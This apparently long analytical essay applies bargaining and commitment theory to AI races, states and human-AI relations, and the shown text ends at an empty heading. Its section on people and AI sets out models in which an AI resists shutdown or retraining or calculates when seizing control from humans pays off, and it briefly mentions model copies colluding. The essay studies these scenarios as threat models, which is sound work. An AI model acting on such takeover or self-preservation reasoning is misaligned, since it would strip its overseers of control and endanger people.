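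Drexler's services model mainly lowers *g*. A firm that only translates documents can't extort much by threatening to stop, and if its customers can easily switch to another supplier, *L* is also high. But a company that provides thousands of services could threaten to withdraw them all at once, and then *g* depends on the size of the company.

Gradual diffusion raises *N*, because decades of adoption bring many renewals. It also lowers *g* if Narayanan is right that reaching a milestone first doesn't bring the economic rewards by itself. Continuous takeoff has a much smaller effect on its own. If the takeoff lasts three years, as Davidson forecast, and the parties renegotiate every year, there are only three later dealings, and the limit is about 2.7 times *L*.

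All of this assumes that later counterparts find out what happened and can respond. If only half of them hear about the threat, the expected loss per deal is half as large, and so is the largest gain from a threat that the loss can outweigh.

### Dividing a large issue into small ones

Splitting the same later business into more contracts doesn't by itself strengthen restraint, because *L* falls as *N* rises. Splitting the current bargain helps more, because it lowers *g* without reducing the value of the later business.

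The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how dividing a bargain into small parts can help two parties agree. He imagined two parties who would each give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Each is tempted to keep its own money once the other has paid, so they may never agree. If they divide the donations into small instalments, each can test the other's good faith cheaply and stop as soon as the other cheats.

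Suppose two parties pay each other in 100 instalments of $10,000, and each values a dollar from the other at $1.50. Every completed round leaves each of them $5,000 better off. Cheating saves $10,000 once and loses $5,000 for each round still to come, so it is profitable only in the last two rounds. If they had exchanged the whole sum at once, cheating would have saved $1 million with no future gains to lose.

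An agreement to slow down AI development could work in a similar way. Two developers might each pause one training run, let inspectors check, and then pause another. The method is less useful when a step can't be reversed. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights to see how its rivals respond can't take them back. An early instalment can also change which side is stronger, so the later ones are no longer the same bargain.

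Even in Schelling's example, if each party knows the other will cheat in the last round, neither has anything to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning can be repeated back to the first.

### The chain-store paradox

The restraint condition assumes that a reputation for toughness harms the party that has it. If later counterparts instead give in to a tough party, *L* is negative, and a long series of small encounters gives that party a reason to be aggressive from the start.

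The economist Reinhard Selten (1978) modelled this with a chain store with branches in 20 towns. One potential rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it should share the market, and the rival should enter. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the last rival, so the chain should share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, and the chain earns 40 in total. But if fighting the first three rivals scared off the other 17, the chain would earn 85. Selten accepted the logic of the argument for sharing but said that in practice he would fight.

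In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. Suppose the rivals think there is a 1 percent chance that the chain is run by someone who always fights. An ordinary chain can then profit from fighting too, because if it ever shared a market, all the later rivals would know it was ordinary and enter.

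With Selten's payoffs, a rival stays out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, a rival with *n* towns left to play, including its own, stays out if it thinks the chance that the chain is stubborn is above (1/2)^*n*. With seven towns left that threshold is about 0.8 percent, so a 1 percent chance is enough to keep the rival out. Rivals therefore stay out of the first 14 of the 20 towns and begin to test the chain only in the last six. If there were 100 towns, they would stay out of the first 94, and the chain would not have to fight in any of those.

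A large AI developer could be in a similar position. If fifty state legislatures were each considering a law it disliked, it might withdraw its products from the first state to pass one, at considerable cost, to deter the other 49. If it faced a single national legislature, it would have no others to deter. So dividing an issue among many small counterparts can encourage aggressive commitment, even though dividing it into instalments between the same two parties discourages it.

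Reputation's effect on a hard bargainer depends on whether the bargainer wants its counterparts to stay away. The chain store benefits when rivals avoid it, but a company that frightens off its customers loses their business. The same four economists showed in 1982 that a little doubt can also sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. In each round, cheating is better for each player whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. If each suspects that the other might return cooperation, both can gain by cooperating until near the end.

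Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1989) proved a much more general result. In their model, a patient party deals with a long line of counterparts, each of whom meets it only once and knows how it has behaved before. If the counterparts think there is some chance, however small, that the party is committed to a certain way of acting, it can count on doing almost as well on average as if it could publicly bind itself to act that way. If they think several commitments are possible, it can count on doing almost as well as it would with the one that suits it best.

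It can do this because it can surprise its counterparts only a limited number of times. If rivals start with a 1 percent suspicion that the chain always fights, and enter only when they think a fight is less likely than not, each fight at least doubles their suspicion. This can happen at most six times, because six doublings raise the suspicion to 64 percent, at which point rivals stay out. A patient chain with thousands of branches can easily afford six price wars.

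Fudenberg and Levine's bound applies to commitments to be honest as well as commitments to carry out threats. If customers will pay more for a reliable supplier, the supplier's best commitment is to be reliable. The bound is much weaker when the counterparts are also long-lived. A national union that expects to face the same company for decades may accept a costly strike to show that it won't give in, which an individual worker would rarely find worthwhile.

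### Why a long future can make agreement harder

A long future can also make the terms of an agreement more valuable. Suppose an aggressive demand wins a party an extra *b* in every period of the agreement. If the agreement lasts one period, *g* equals *b*, and with *d* at 0.95 an endless series of later dealings deters the demand unless *b* is more than 19 times *L*. If the agreement is permanent, the extra terms are worth *b*/(1 − *d*) in total, so the demand is worthwhile if *b* exceeds 0.95 times *L*. Greater patience then does almost nothing to deter the demand, because it raises the value of the extra terms along with the loss from a bad reputation.

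Political scientists had often argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because each can punish the other for cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) pointed out that states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and that they usually disagree about which one to choose.

In his model, two states choose between two deals, one better for each side. Both hold out, although each is worse off without an agreement, until one gives in. After that, they can cooperate or cheat in each period, and a state that is caught cheating loses the other's cooperation for good. When the states give more weight to the future, the agreement is easier to enforce, but the better deal is also worth more and waiting is less painful, so both hold out for longer.

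In one of Fearon's examples, winning the dispute is worth about 20 percent more than losing it, and both states discount the future by 10 percent a year. Even when they take as long to agree as the model allows, the average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 percent. If they discounted the future by only 2 percent a year, the average wait would be five years, and the chance of agreement within a year would fall to about 18 percent.

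Short-term agreements are quicker to reach because there is less to win by holding out. That is a reason to give AI contracts short terms, but an expiry date may not be enough. The screenwriters' contract, for example, expires but carries over terms from the one before. If both sides expect a clause to keep carrying over, they have reason to fight over it as if it were permanent.

Fearon also found that a lopsided deal is harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms gains more by breaking it. A hard bargainer may therefore have to leave the other side enough to make the deal worth keeping. The worse off the weaker side would be without an agreement, the smaller that amount is.

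Fearon's evidence comes mostly from trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. Two rounds later, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while they argued over farm subsidies. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military production indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to wait for better terms, despite the cost of the arms race.

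He didn't test the theory systematically, and he acknowledged that complexity and domestic politics also delay agreements. The model's result also depends on allowing only two deals. In standard models where the parties can propose any split and know each other's circumstances, they typically agree at once. Long delays can still occur when each side is unsure how much the other can bear, because holding out is then a way to show strength.

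Fearon's model suggests that talks will hardly be serious if nobody can check compliance. American and Soviet negotiators made little progress on arms control in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused inspections. Satellite photography later made it possible to bargain over limits on missiles. If somebody finds a comparably good way to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, agreeing on where to set a limit could become harder, because the parties could then be held to it.

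### One policy in millions of copies

In all these models, each party makes its own decisions. But a single AI model may negotiate for millions of customers at once. If every copy follows the same policy, whoever sets that policy makes one commitment that covers millions of bargains.

Suppose a million copies could each extract an extra $100 by threatening to walk away at the last moment. If one copy does it and everybody hears, the developer puts a million relationships at risk for $100, so it has a very strong reason to prevent it. But if all the copies do it on the same afternoon, they take $100 million before anybody can react. Compared with one copy dealing with one customer, the gain and the later losses are both a million times as large, so the restraint condition is the same. The customers have lost the protection of Schelling's instalments, which would have let them see a small betrayal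 before they risked a large one.

Running many copies of a model also makes it easier to build a reputation. Fudenberg and Levine's argument implies that a handful of fights may be enough to convince the other side that a policy never gives in. Those lost deals would matter to a shop with 20 branches, but a model that negotiates a million times a day could make up for them within minutes. A customer who resists loses the full benefit of the deal and barely affects the policy. Customers might do better by negotiating through a union or a trade association, which can refuse a million deals at once.

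A tough policy does worse as it becomes common, because its copies meet each other more often. In the game of Chicken described earlier, driving straight earns 5 against someone who swerves and −10 against someone who doesn't. If a share *s* of a driver's encounters are with copies that also drive straight, and everybody else swerves, the driver averages 5 − 15*s* by driving straight. Always swerving would earn 1, so driving straight does worse than swerving once more than about 27 percent of encounters are with copies. The policy's designer could avoid the crashes by teaching the copies to recognise each other and share the gains, but that would amount to collusion against everyone else.

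It is less clear whose future counts, the developer's or the model's. A developer may expect to be in business for decades, while a particular model may be replaced within months. If the model follows a policy chosen to benefit its developer, the developer's reputation restrains it. If it has goals of its own and expects its successor not to share them, few later dealings matter to it, however long the company lasts.

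### Trade or confrontation: two models of people and AI

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post, notes that only a few formal models deal with bargaining between people and advanced AI. Two of these models lead to quite different conclusions about patience.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems whose goals partly conflict with ours. These systems have some chance of winning a fight with humans, but they could not fight without losses. Under current law they are property, and their owners can switch them off or retrain them whenever a better-behaved version is available. An AI that cares about its goals has a reason to resist this, and the authorities would side with the owner.

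In the first game, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, though each would get more if neither did. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

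Courts could enforce smaller contracts. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from each trade and can then trade again. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking. The trades replace one large conflict with a long series of small bargains, as in the incremental transition.

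Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But under the restraint condition, even endless rounds may not be enough. With *d* at 0.95, endless trade at 3 a round is worth only 60. It is worth more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. That is achievable if the parties trade every day, since they could then discount the future by almost 20 percent a year. If they trade once a year, they would have to discount it by less than 0.06 percent. The payoffs are only illustrative, but many quick trades do more for peace than a few slow ones of the same size.

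Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants to hold back while the other attacks. The more trade is worth, the more risk of attack each side can tolerate. If trade is worth 5,001, a side that thinks there is even a 0.1 percent chance of being attacked does better to attack first. The tolerable risk rises to 50 percent if trade is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds, and to about 83 percent if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

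In *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Salib argued that reputation wouldn't be enough without legal rights, because it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and strangers need contract law behind it. An AI without property rights also couldn't keep its earnings, since its owner could take them. In *48*, an interview with Filan (2026), Guive Assadi said he would give AIs similar rights only once they have desires that persist from one context to another, which he thought current systems lacked.

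Cooperation can also unravel from the end if both sides know which round is the last, as in the chain-store paradox. The argument also depends on people still having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they could have something to sell long after AIs surpass us at every task, because an AI whose time is very valuable may still gain by paying people to do less valuable work. They accept that this would fail if energy were scarce and keeping people alive used too much of it. They would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves, since millions of copies with identical goals could act as one party and overturn the balance.

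Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns 1 in each period it runs under human control, with a fixed chance each period that people will shut it down permanently. The AI can instead seize control, taking a one-off loss and then earning 1 in every later period without risk. If the discount factor *d* is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent, staying under human control is worth about 50.25, and seizing control is worth 99 before subtracting the loss. The AI therefore gains by seizing control if the loss is below about 48.75.

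Saklakov finds that a stable peace is possible only if confrontation would leave the AI worse off. If it would not, people who understood this would shut the AI down first. Even when peace is possible, people who wrongly expect an attack might still strike.

Patience makes confrontation more attractive in Saklakov's model because the AI's earnings continue after an attack and are safer. With *d* at 0.95 instead of 0.99, the AI would accept a cost of only about 2.2. Patience has the opposite effect in Salib and Goldstein's model, where an attack ends the trade and a patient AI therefore has more to lose.

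Changing two of Saklakov's assumptions shows that an AI's incentive to seize control depends heavily on what it would lose. He assumes that an attempt always succeeds. If failure meant permanent shutdown, an AI with *d* at 0.99 wouldn't try unless it had at least a 51 percent chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. He also assumes that the AI needs nothing from people. If about half of its earnings came from trading with them and would stop after a confrontation, seizing control would leave it no better off, even if success were certain and the attempt had no other downside.

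Reducing the chance of shutdown would also help. If it fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per period, the AI would accept a loss of only about 8 to escape the risk. But Salib and Goldstein doubt that people would keep a bare promise not to shut AIs down, because they would lose a lot by keeping it. Trade gives people a self-interested reason to let the AI continue.

The opposite approach is to threaten the AI with destruction unless it obeys. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that this works only if the designers keep a permanent advantage in information and physical power, and proposes a mutually beneficial contract instead. In Saklakov's model, a greater risk of shutdown makes the AI more willing to fight, but this is partly because good behaviour does not reduce the risk. A threat that applied only to misbehaviour would give the AI a reason to comply, if people could detect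 misbehaviour and the AI believed they would spare it if it behaved well. That belief is hardest to sustain when either side expects the balance of power to change.

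## Models of shifting power: when small steps keep the peace and when they do not

### Why a rising party's promise is hard to believe

Repeated dealing restrains a party because its counterpart can punish it later. This restraint weakens if the party is growing stronger, since the counterpart may be too weak by then to punish it.

Suppose one country could probably win a fight against another today, but the other is catching up because its AI systems are improving faster. The rising country wants to be left alone, and promises to be generous once it is strong. But by then it will be able to get more by fighting or threatening to fight than by keeping its promise, and no court can enforce the promise. It also may not be able to compensate the declining country in advance, because the most it can hand over this year is this year's benefits, and the declining country's advantage may be worth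 many years of them. The declining country can foresee this, so it may attack while it still has the advantage.

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows that the same problem explains coups and civil wars in several earlier models. In one, a poor majority governs and a rich elite can mount a coup only during an economic crisis. The majority offers to keep taxes low for years, but the crisis will probably end soon, and without the threat of a coup the majority would have no reason to keep its promise. The elite therefore mounts the coup during the crisis, even though this destroys part of the country's income.

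Fighting in these models means any act that wastes some of the benefits to lock in a share of the rest, and it need not be violent. Suppose a political party governs in one year out of ten and its rival governs in the other nine. Each party gets 1 from a year in which only its own policy is in force, 0.6 from a year in which both policies are, and nothing from a year in which its policy has been repealed. If both left each other's policies alone, each would average about 0.6. But the rival will repeal the weak party's policy whenever it governs, because that raises its average to 0.9. While the weak party is in office, it can entrench its policy in procedures that nobody can undo. Even if this wastes a fifth of the policy's value, the party averages 0.48 a year instead of 0.1. Powell cites evidence that American fiscal conservatives who expected to lose control of a state legislature were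 more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items. A government that expects to lose influence over AI has a similar reason to pass rules that its successors can't change.

### Powell's condition

Let *T* be the total value of everything the two countries will ever divide. Let *D* be what the declining country could secure by fighting now, *R* what the rising country could secure by fighting now, and *R*′ what the rising country could secure by fighting one period later. As before, *d* is the discount factor. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell shows that peaceful agreement fails if

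*dR*′ − *R* > *T* − (*D* + *R*)

The left side is the shift in power within one period, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding conflict, which is what fighting would have destroyed. Adding *D* + *R* to both sides gives *D* + *dR*′ > *T*. The declining country won't accept less than *D* now, the rising country won't accept less than *R*′ later, and these claims together exceed what there is to divide.

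This can happen even if neither country misjudges the other. The condition can't hold if the countries' relative strength never changes, which is why Powell finds that endlessly repeated games with patient players always have peaceful solutions.

### A worked example

Suppose the total value is 1 and *d* is 0.95 a year. The declining country would win a fight now with probability *p*₀ = 0.8, and fighting destroys a share *c* = 0.1 of the total value. If the country fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

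First suppose that the declining country's chance of winning will drop to 0.3 next year. The rising country could then secure 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 by fighting, which is worth 0.60 today. The declining country can therefore keep at most 0.40 by staying at peace, even if it takes everything this year. That is less than it could expect from fighting now, so it fights. In Powell's condition, the shift in power is 0.42, because the amount the rising country can secure grows from 0.18 to 0.60, while the surplus is only 0.10. A permanent split that gave the declining country 0.75 and the rising country 0.25 would be better for both than war, but the rising country would break it next year.

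Suppose the declining country's chance of winning falls by 0.1 a year for five years. Each step passes Powell's test. In the first year, for example, what the rising country can secure increases by about 0.08, from 0.18 to about 0.26, which is less than the surplus. But the declining country can look five years ahead, when its rival will be able to secure 0.63, worth 0.49 today. Peace then leaves the declining country at most 0.51, so it still fights.

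To cover such cases, the test has to consider every future year *k*, with *p*ₖ as the declining country's chance of winning in that year. It fights if

*p*₀(1 − *c*) > 1 − the largest value of *d*^*k*(1 − *p*ₖ)(1 − *c*)

If the decline takes seventeen equal yearly steps, the rising country's most valuable claim is the one it will have in thirteen years, worth 0.27 today. The declining country can keep up to 0.73 by staying at peace, slightly more than the 0.72 it expects from war, so it no longer has this reason to fight. But the agreement would require the rising country to give up nearly all the benefits for about the first thirteen years.

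Powell's condition is sufficient for a breakdown but not necessary. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) shows that slow shifts can also lead to war if they persist for long enough. The five-step decline is an example. The seventeen-step decline avoids war only because the declining country cares much less about the distant future. If *d* were 0.99, the same decline would have to take 82 years to avoid it.

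### Speed and smoothness

Seventeen steps keep the peace because they spread the decline over seventeen years, not because each step is small. If the five-year decline came in 60 monthly steps, each would lower the declining country's chance of winning by less than one percentage point. But the most the country could keep by staying at peace would still be only 0.51, and it fights if that amount is below 0.72. The table shows the most it can keep as its chance of winning falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.3.

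| Length of the decline | *d* = 0.95 a year | *d* = 0.99 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 3 years | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 5 years | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 10 years | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 17 years | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 40 years | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Continuity alone therefore doesn't keep the peace. In a three-year takeoff, the length Davidson forecast, a shift of this size leads to a fight however smooth it is. With a discount factor *d* of 0.95, a three-year takeoff is safe only if the declining country's chance of winning falls by no more than about 16 percentage points in total. If AI changes the balance of power as slowly as electricity changed factories, over some 40 years, a country with a discount factor of 0.95 has no reason of this kind to fight, but one with a discount factor of 0.99 still does. A government that thinks its country's survival is at stake may well be that patient.

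The danger depends on the change in relative strength, so a very fast takeoff can be safe if the countries advance together, and a much slower one can be dangerous if one country's lead keeps growing. Powell suspected that differences in economic growth usually shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he admitted it was hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. AI could shift military power much faster if it began to improve itself.

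### The cost of fighting and the advantage of surprise

The example assumes that fighting destroys only a tenth of the total. If it destroyed more than about 29 percent, the declining country would stay at peace even in the three-year takeoff. A nuclear war would destroy far more, which is a good reason to doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over AI. Sabotaging a data centre might destroy much less, at least if the other side didn't retaliate.

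AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. It also cites James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat these methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. If he is right, the shift in power may never happen, but a government that expects it could still be quick to attack in a crisis.

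Slowing the transition is little help when the advantage comes from striking first. Suppose two countries are equally strong, but whichever attacks first raises its chance of winning by *f* and lowers the other's by the same amount. A country that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack, so waiting shifts power. Powell shows that no division is safe for both if 2*f*(1 − *c*) is greater than *c*, where *c* is the share of the total that fighting destroys. If that share is a tenth, *f* needs to exceed only about 5.6 percentage points. A cyberattack that disabled the other side's defences could easily give that large an advantage, whether AI had taken three years or thirty to make it possible.

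Peace can also fail without any shift in power if it costs too much to maintain. Suppose two equal countries each get half of the benefits, but each must spend 8 percent of the total to keep up with the other, leaving it with 42 percent. If war destroys 10 percent and the winner takes the rest and no longer needs the spending, each country has an even chance of getting 90 percent, so it can expect 45 percent on average from fighting. An endless AI race could lead to war in this way even if nobody ever gained a lead.

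### Doubt about the shift

So far the declining country has known exactly what is coming. If it instead thinks its odds might drop from 0.8 to 0.3 next year but will otherwise stay the same, it does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of a drop below about 25 percent.

Patell and Guest (2026) rely on this kind of doubt in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which considers how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage through AI. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up eventually. The United States then needs only to make attacking look worse to the rival than waiting, which is much easier than proving that the United States will be harmless forever.

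Uncertainty can also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments may form very different views of the balance of power, and each may expect to win. And if the declining country learns that the shift is coming, it has more reason to fight than before. Better measurements of AI progress would therefore calm a rival only if they showed that its position was fairly safe.

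Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* raises both problems for people and AI systems. It argues that misjudgements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. The declining party may be people, if AI systems keep improving, or a particular AI system, if its developer is about to replace it.

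### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest explain why the usual ways of proving good intentions work badly here. A public promise puts a country's reputation at stake, but a country that dominates all the others may not need a good reputation. Even if the promise was sincere, the country's intentions may change once it has that much power.

A country can't prove it is peaceful by making a sacrifice either. Suppose a peaceful country would gain 50 from developing AI undisturbed, and an aggressive one would gain 100 because it plans to dominate its rivals afterwards. The aggressive country would make any sacrifice that the peaceful one would, so a sacrifice doesn't show which kind of country made it.

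A deposit is more promising, because a country loses it only by breaking its word. But the deposit has to remain valuable after the shift. One worth 5 percent of national income today would be worth only half a percent if AI made the economy ten times as large.

The most reliable approach would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Rivals would have to check that the systems they know about refuse, and that no secret systems exist. The AI systems would also have to refuse to build successors that lack the same limits. Even then, ordinary research might produce technology that a country could use to dominate others. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult if the shift is certain, but that several measures together might achieve it, especially with technical breakthroughs.

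The countries might do better to bargain over the shift itself. In the one-year example, the rising country can expect only 0.18 if its rival attacks now. It would be better off agreeing to stay weak in return for a quarter of the benefits. This works only if the rising country is willing to stop growing stronger and inspectors can confirm that it has.

Like a developer that is falling further behind, the declining country has a reason to demand such a deal early and to commit itself to attacking if the demand is refused. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says some leaders may turn to preventive action when they fear a rival's monopoly on advanced AI. If the rising country has already committed itself never to accept limits, there will be an attack unless one side breaks its commitment.

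### Concessions in slices

In these examples, power shifts regardless of what the parties agree to. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) instead studies cases where one side grows stronger because the other gives something up. Its main example is territory, which is valuable in itself and also supports an army. Computing power and control over public services could play the same role in the AI transition.

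In each period, one country proposes a new division of the territory, and the other accepts or fights. A country's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. The winner of a war keeps all the territory permanently. Fearon proved that the countries never fight in this model if small changes in territory cause only small changes in the chance of winning. The country making the proposals can always find a demand just small enough for the other to accept.

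In the simplest version, a country's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and the country making demands can take a slice of *w*(1 − *d*)² in each period, where *w* is what a war would cost the other country. Suppose each country starts with half, all the territory yields 1 per period, *d* is 0.95 and *w* is 2. Owning all the territory forever is worth 20, so the other country can expect half of 20, minus the war's cost of 2, or 8, from fighting. If it instead gives up half a percent of the territory, it gets 0.495 this period and can expect 7.9 from fighting in the next, which is worth about 7.5 now. The total is again 8, so it has no reason to fight over the slice. The same holds in each later period, and after 100 periods it has lost everything without a war.

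Slices are larger when war would do the weaker side more damage, and smaller when both sides are patient. The final outcome depends on how much each slice changes the balance of power. In this example, if each percentage point of territory moves the chance of winning by half a percentage point, the slices shrink and the weaker side permanently keeps about 30 percent of the territory. If each percentage point moves it by one and a half, the slices grow and the weaker side is eliminated after about 60 periods.

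For AI, this makes the returns to computing power very important. If a developer with 10 percent more computing power is only slightly stronger, a few concessions may lead to a stable balance. If the extra computing power lets the developer improve its AI systems faster and use them to gain still more computing power, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse.

War becomes possible again if a concession causes a sudden jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. In Fearon's model, any jump can be enough if the countries are patient. Powell traces this to an assumption that makes the losses from war negligible compared with the benefits of a long future. If war instead destroys a fixed share *c* of all benefits, the jump has to be at least *c*/(1 − *c*) to guarantee a war, or about 11 percentage points when *c* is 0.1. A government probably doesn't cause a jump that large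 by handing its routine paperwork to an AI system, but it might by handing over the only means of switching the system off.

A long series of small changes leads to peace in Fearon's model but can lead to war in Krainin's. The results differ because the weaker side in Fearon's model can stop the shift by refusing the next demand, so the stronger side has to keep each demand acceptable. A country can't stop a rival's AI research by refusing to sign an agreement. Small steps are therefore more likely to keep the peace when people are handing over authority than when one developer is outpacing another.

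But slicing also gives the weaker side a reason to make an aggressive commitment. If it could bind itself to fight over the first slice, and the other side believed it, it would keep half the territory, worth 10 instead of 8. The stronger side would gain by first binding itself to take the slice. If both bind themselves, they fight a war over half a percent of the territory.

### Gradual disempowerment

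*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any coordinated attempt to seize power. Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. A government that gets most of its taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If nearly all its revenue came from AI companies, it would have less reason to, and only elections and the law might stop it from neglecting its citizens.

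Competition between firms and between countries drives the process. The effects also reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich through automation can lobby for laws that allow more of it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs.

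This resembles Fearon's slices, except that in his model somebody chooses each slice and wants the next one. Here each firm or ministry may want only to cut its own costs, so people have nobody to threaten and no single demand to refuse. A commitment race is therefore unlikely, but people could lose just as much.

The option to fight also limits how much the stronger side can take at each step in Fearon's model, because it has to leave the weaker side at least as well off as a war would. For people facing AI, the equivalent option is often to strike. If AI can do their work, a strike costs the employer very little, and people may discover how weak they have become only when they try it. They would need to make joint commitments beforehand, perhaps through laws that reserve certain decisions for people. These commitments don't threaten anybody with a damaging conflict, but a country might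 hesitate to make them alone if it would then fall behind.

### Several turning points

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios make people too passive. He thinks the scenarios include the feedback that speeds up the loss of control but omit the feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as strikes, new political movements and regulation. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The direct effects of these protests were often short-lived, but the workers threatened today include many skilled professionals who may be better able to organise.

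Jedlička therefore expects several turning points instead of one smooth path. The transition could speed up in one country, stall in another and reverse in a third, partly because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions. He also thinks that the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before superintelligence exists. He compares this effect to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

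Models of shifting power support part of this critique. Suppose a strike by translators would stop 90 percent of a publisher's output today but only 30 percent in three years, once AI does more of the work. The translators would then have a strong reason to demand permanent guarantees now, and the publisher would have a strong reason to delay. Occupations could reach this point at different times, even if AI improves smoothly.

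But the translators have to see the change coming and act together. If automation instead removes one task at a time from thousands of unconnected workplaces, a revolt is harder to organise, and the smooth path that Kulveit and colleagues describe becomes more plausible. Jedlička notes that they also assume security forces equipped with AI could hold back a revolution. He answers with historical analogies and social theory, but acknowledges that he hasn't specified when each mechanism would prevail. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

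A revolt would be most effective while governments and companies still depended on the people taking part. This gives people who expect to lose that leverage a reason to act early, and anyone who expects a revolt a reason to prepare for it, for instance by automating police work before clerical work.

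## Experiments with people and with AI agents

### Dividing money with someone who is growing stronger

Theory predicts that people who are about to lose their leverage will use it early. Tingley (2011) tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* by having pairs of students repeatedly divide a dollar while one of them grew stronger.

In each period, player A proposes how to split a dollar. If player B accepts, they go on to the next period. If B refuses, each pays 20 cents and a computer picks a winner, who takes the whole dollar in that period and every later one. A has a 30 percent chance of winning in the first period and a 70 percent chance from the second period on, and both players know this. The chance that the game continues after each period is 30 percent in one version and 70 percent in the other, so games last 1.4 or 3.3 periods on average.

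In the longer game, B can expect $2.13 from refusing the first offer. Accepting is worth only $1.56 even if A hands over the whole first dollar, because A will then be strong enough to keep 76 cents of each later dollar. B should therefore refuse any first offer. In the shorter game, refusing is worth 80 cents and accepting is worth up to $1.07, so B should accept any offer of at least 73 cents.

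Each version had 36 students, who played 11 partners in turn and then played them all again. In the second round, they refused 63 percent of first offers in the longer game and 51 percent in the shorter one. That difference could be chance (p = 0.08), but it was much clearer for offers of 70 cents or more, where they refused 61 percent in the longer game and 35 percent in the shorter one. The overall refusal rates had been almost identical in the first round, so the students seem to have needed practice to anticipate what would happen later in the game.

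The theory's predictions were right in direction but far off in size. It predicts that B refuses every first offer in the longer game, yet the students playing B accepted more than a third of them. In the shorter game every pair could have avoided fighting, but about half fought. One reason is that A offered too little, an average of 63 cents when B should have held out for 73.

Tingley's result is evidence against the simplest version of the incremental view, in which expecting more dealings makes everyone more careful. But the students in the experiment faced the whole power shift at once. With the same payoffs, the theory predicts that A and B can agree in the longer game if A's chance of winning rises in equal steps over three periods instead of all in one. The result gives more reason to worry about a fast takeoff with one clear leader than about gradual diffusion.

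In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), Quek also tested this theory in the laboratory, using games based on the explanations for war that Fearon proposed in 1995. One of these is that a rising party can't bind itself to be generous later. The games isolate each explanation, so this problem isn't confused with, say, a misjudgement of the other side's strength. Quek got positive results, then looked for the same reasoning in Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War.

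### Reputations for honesty and for toughness

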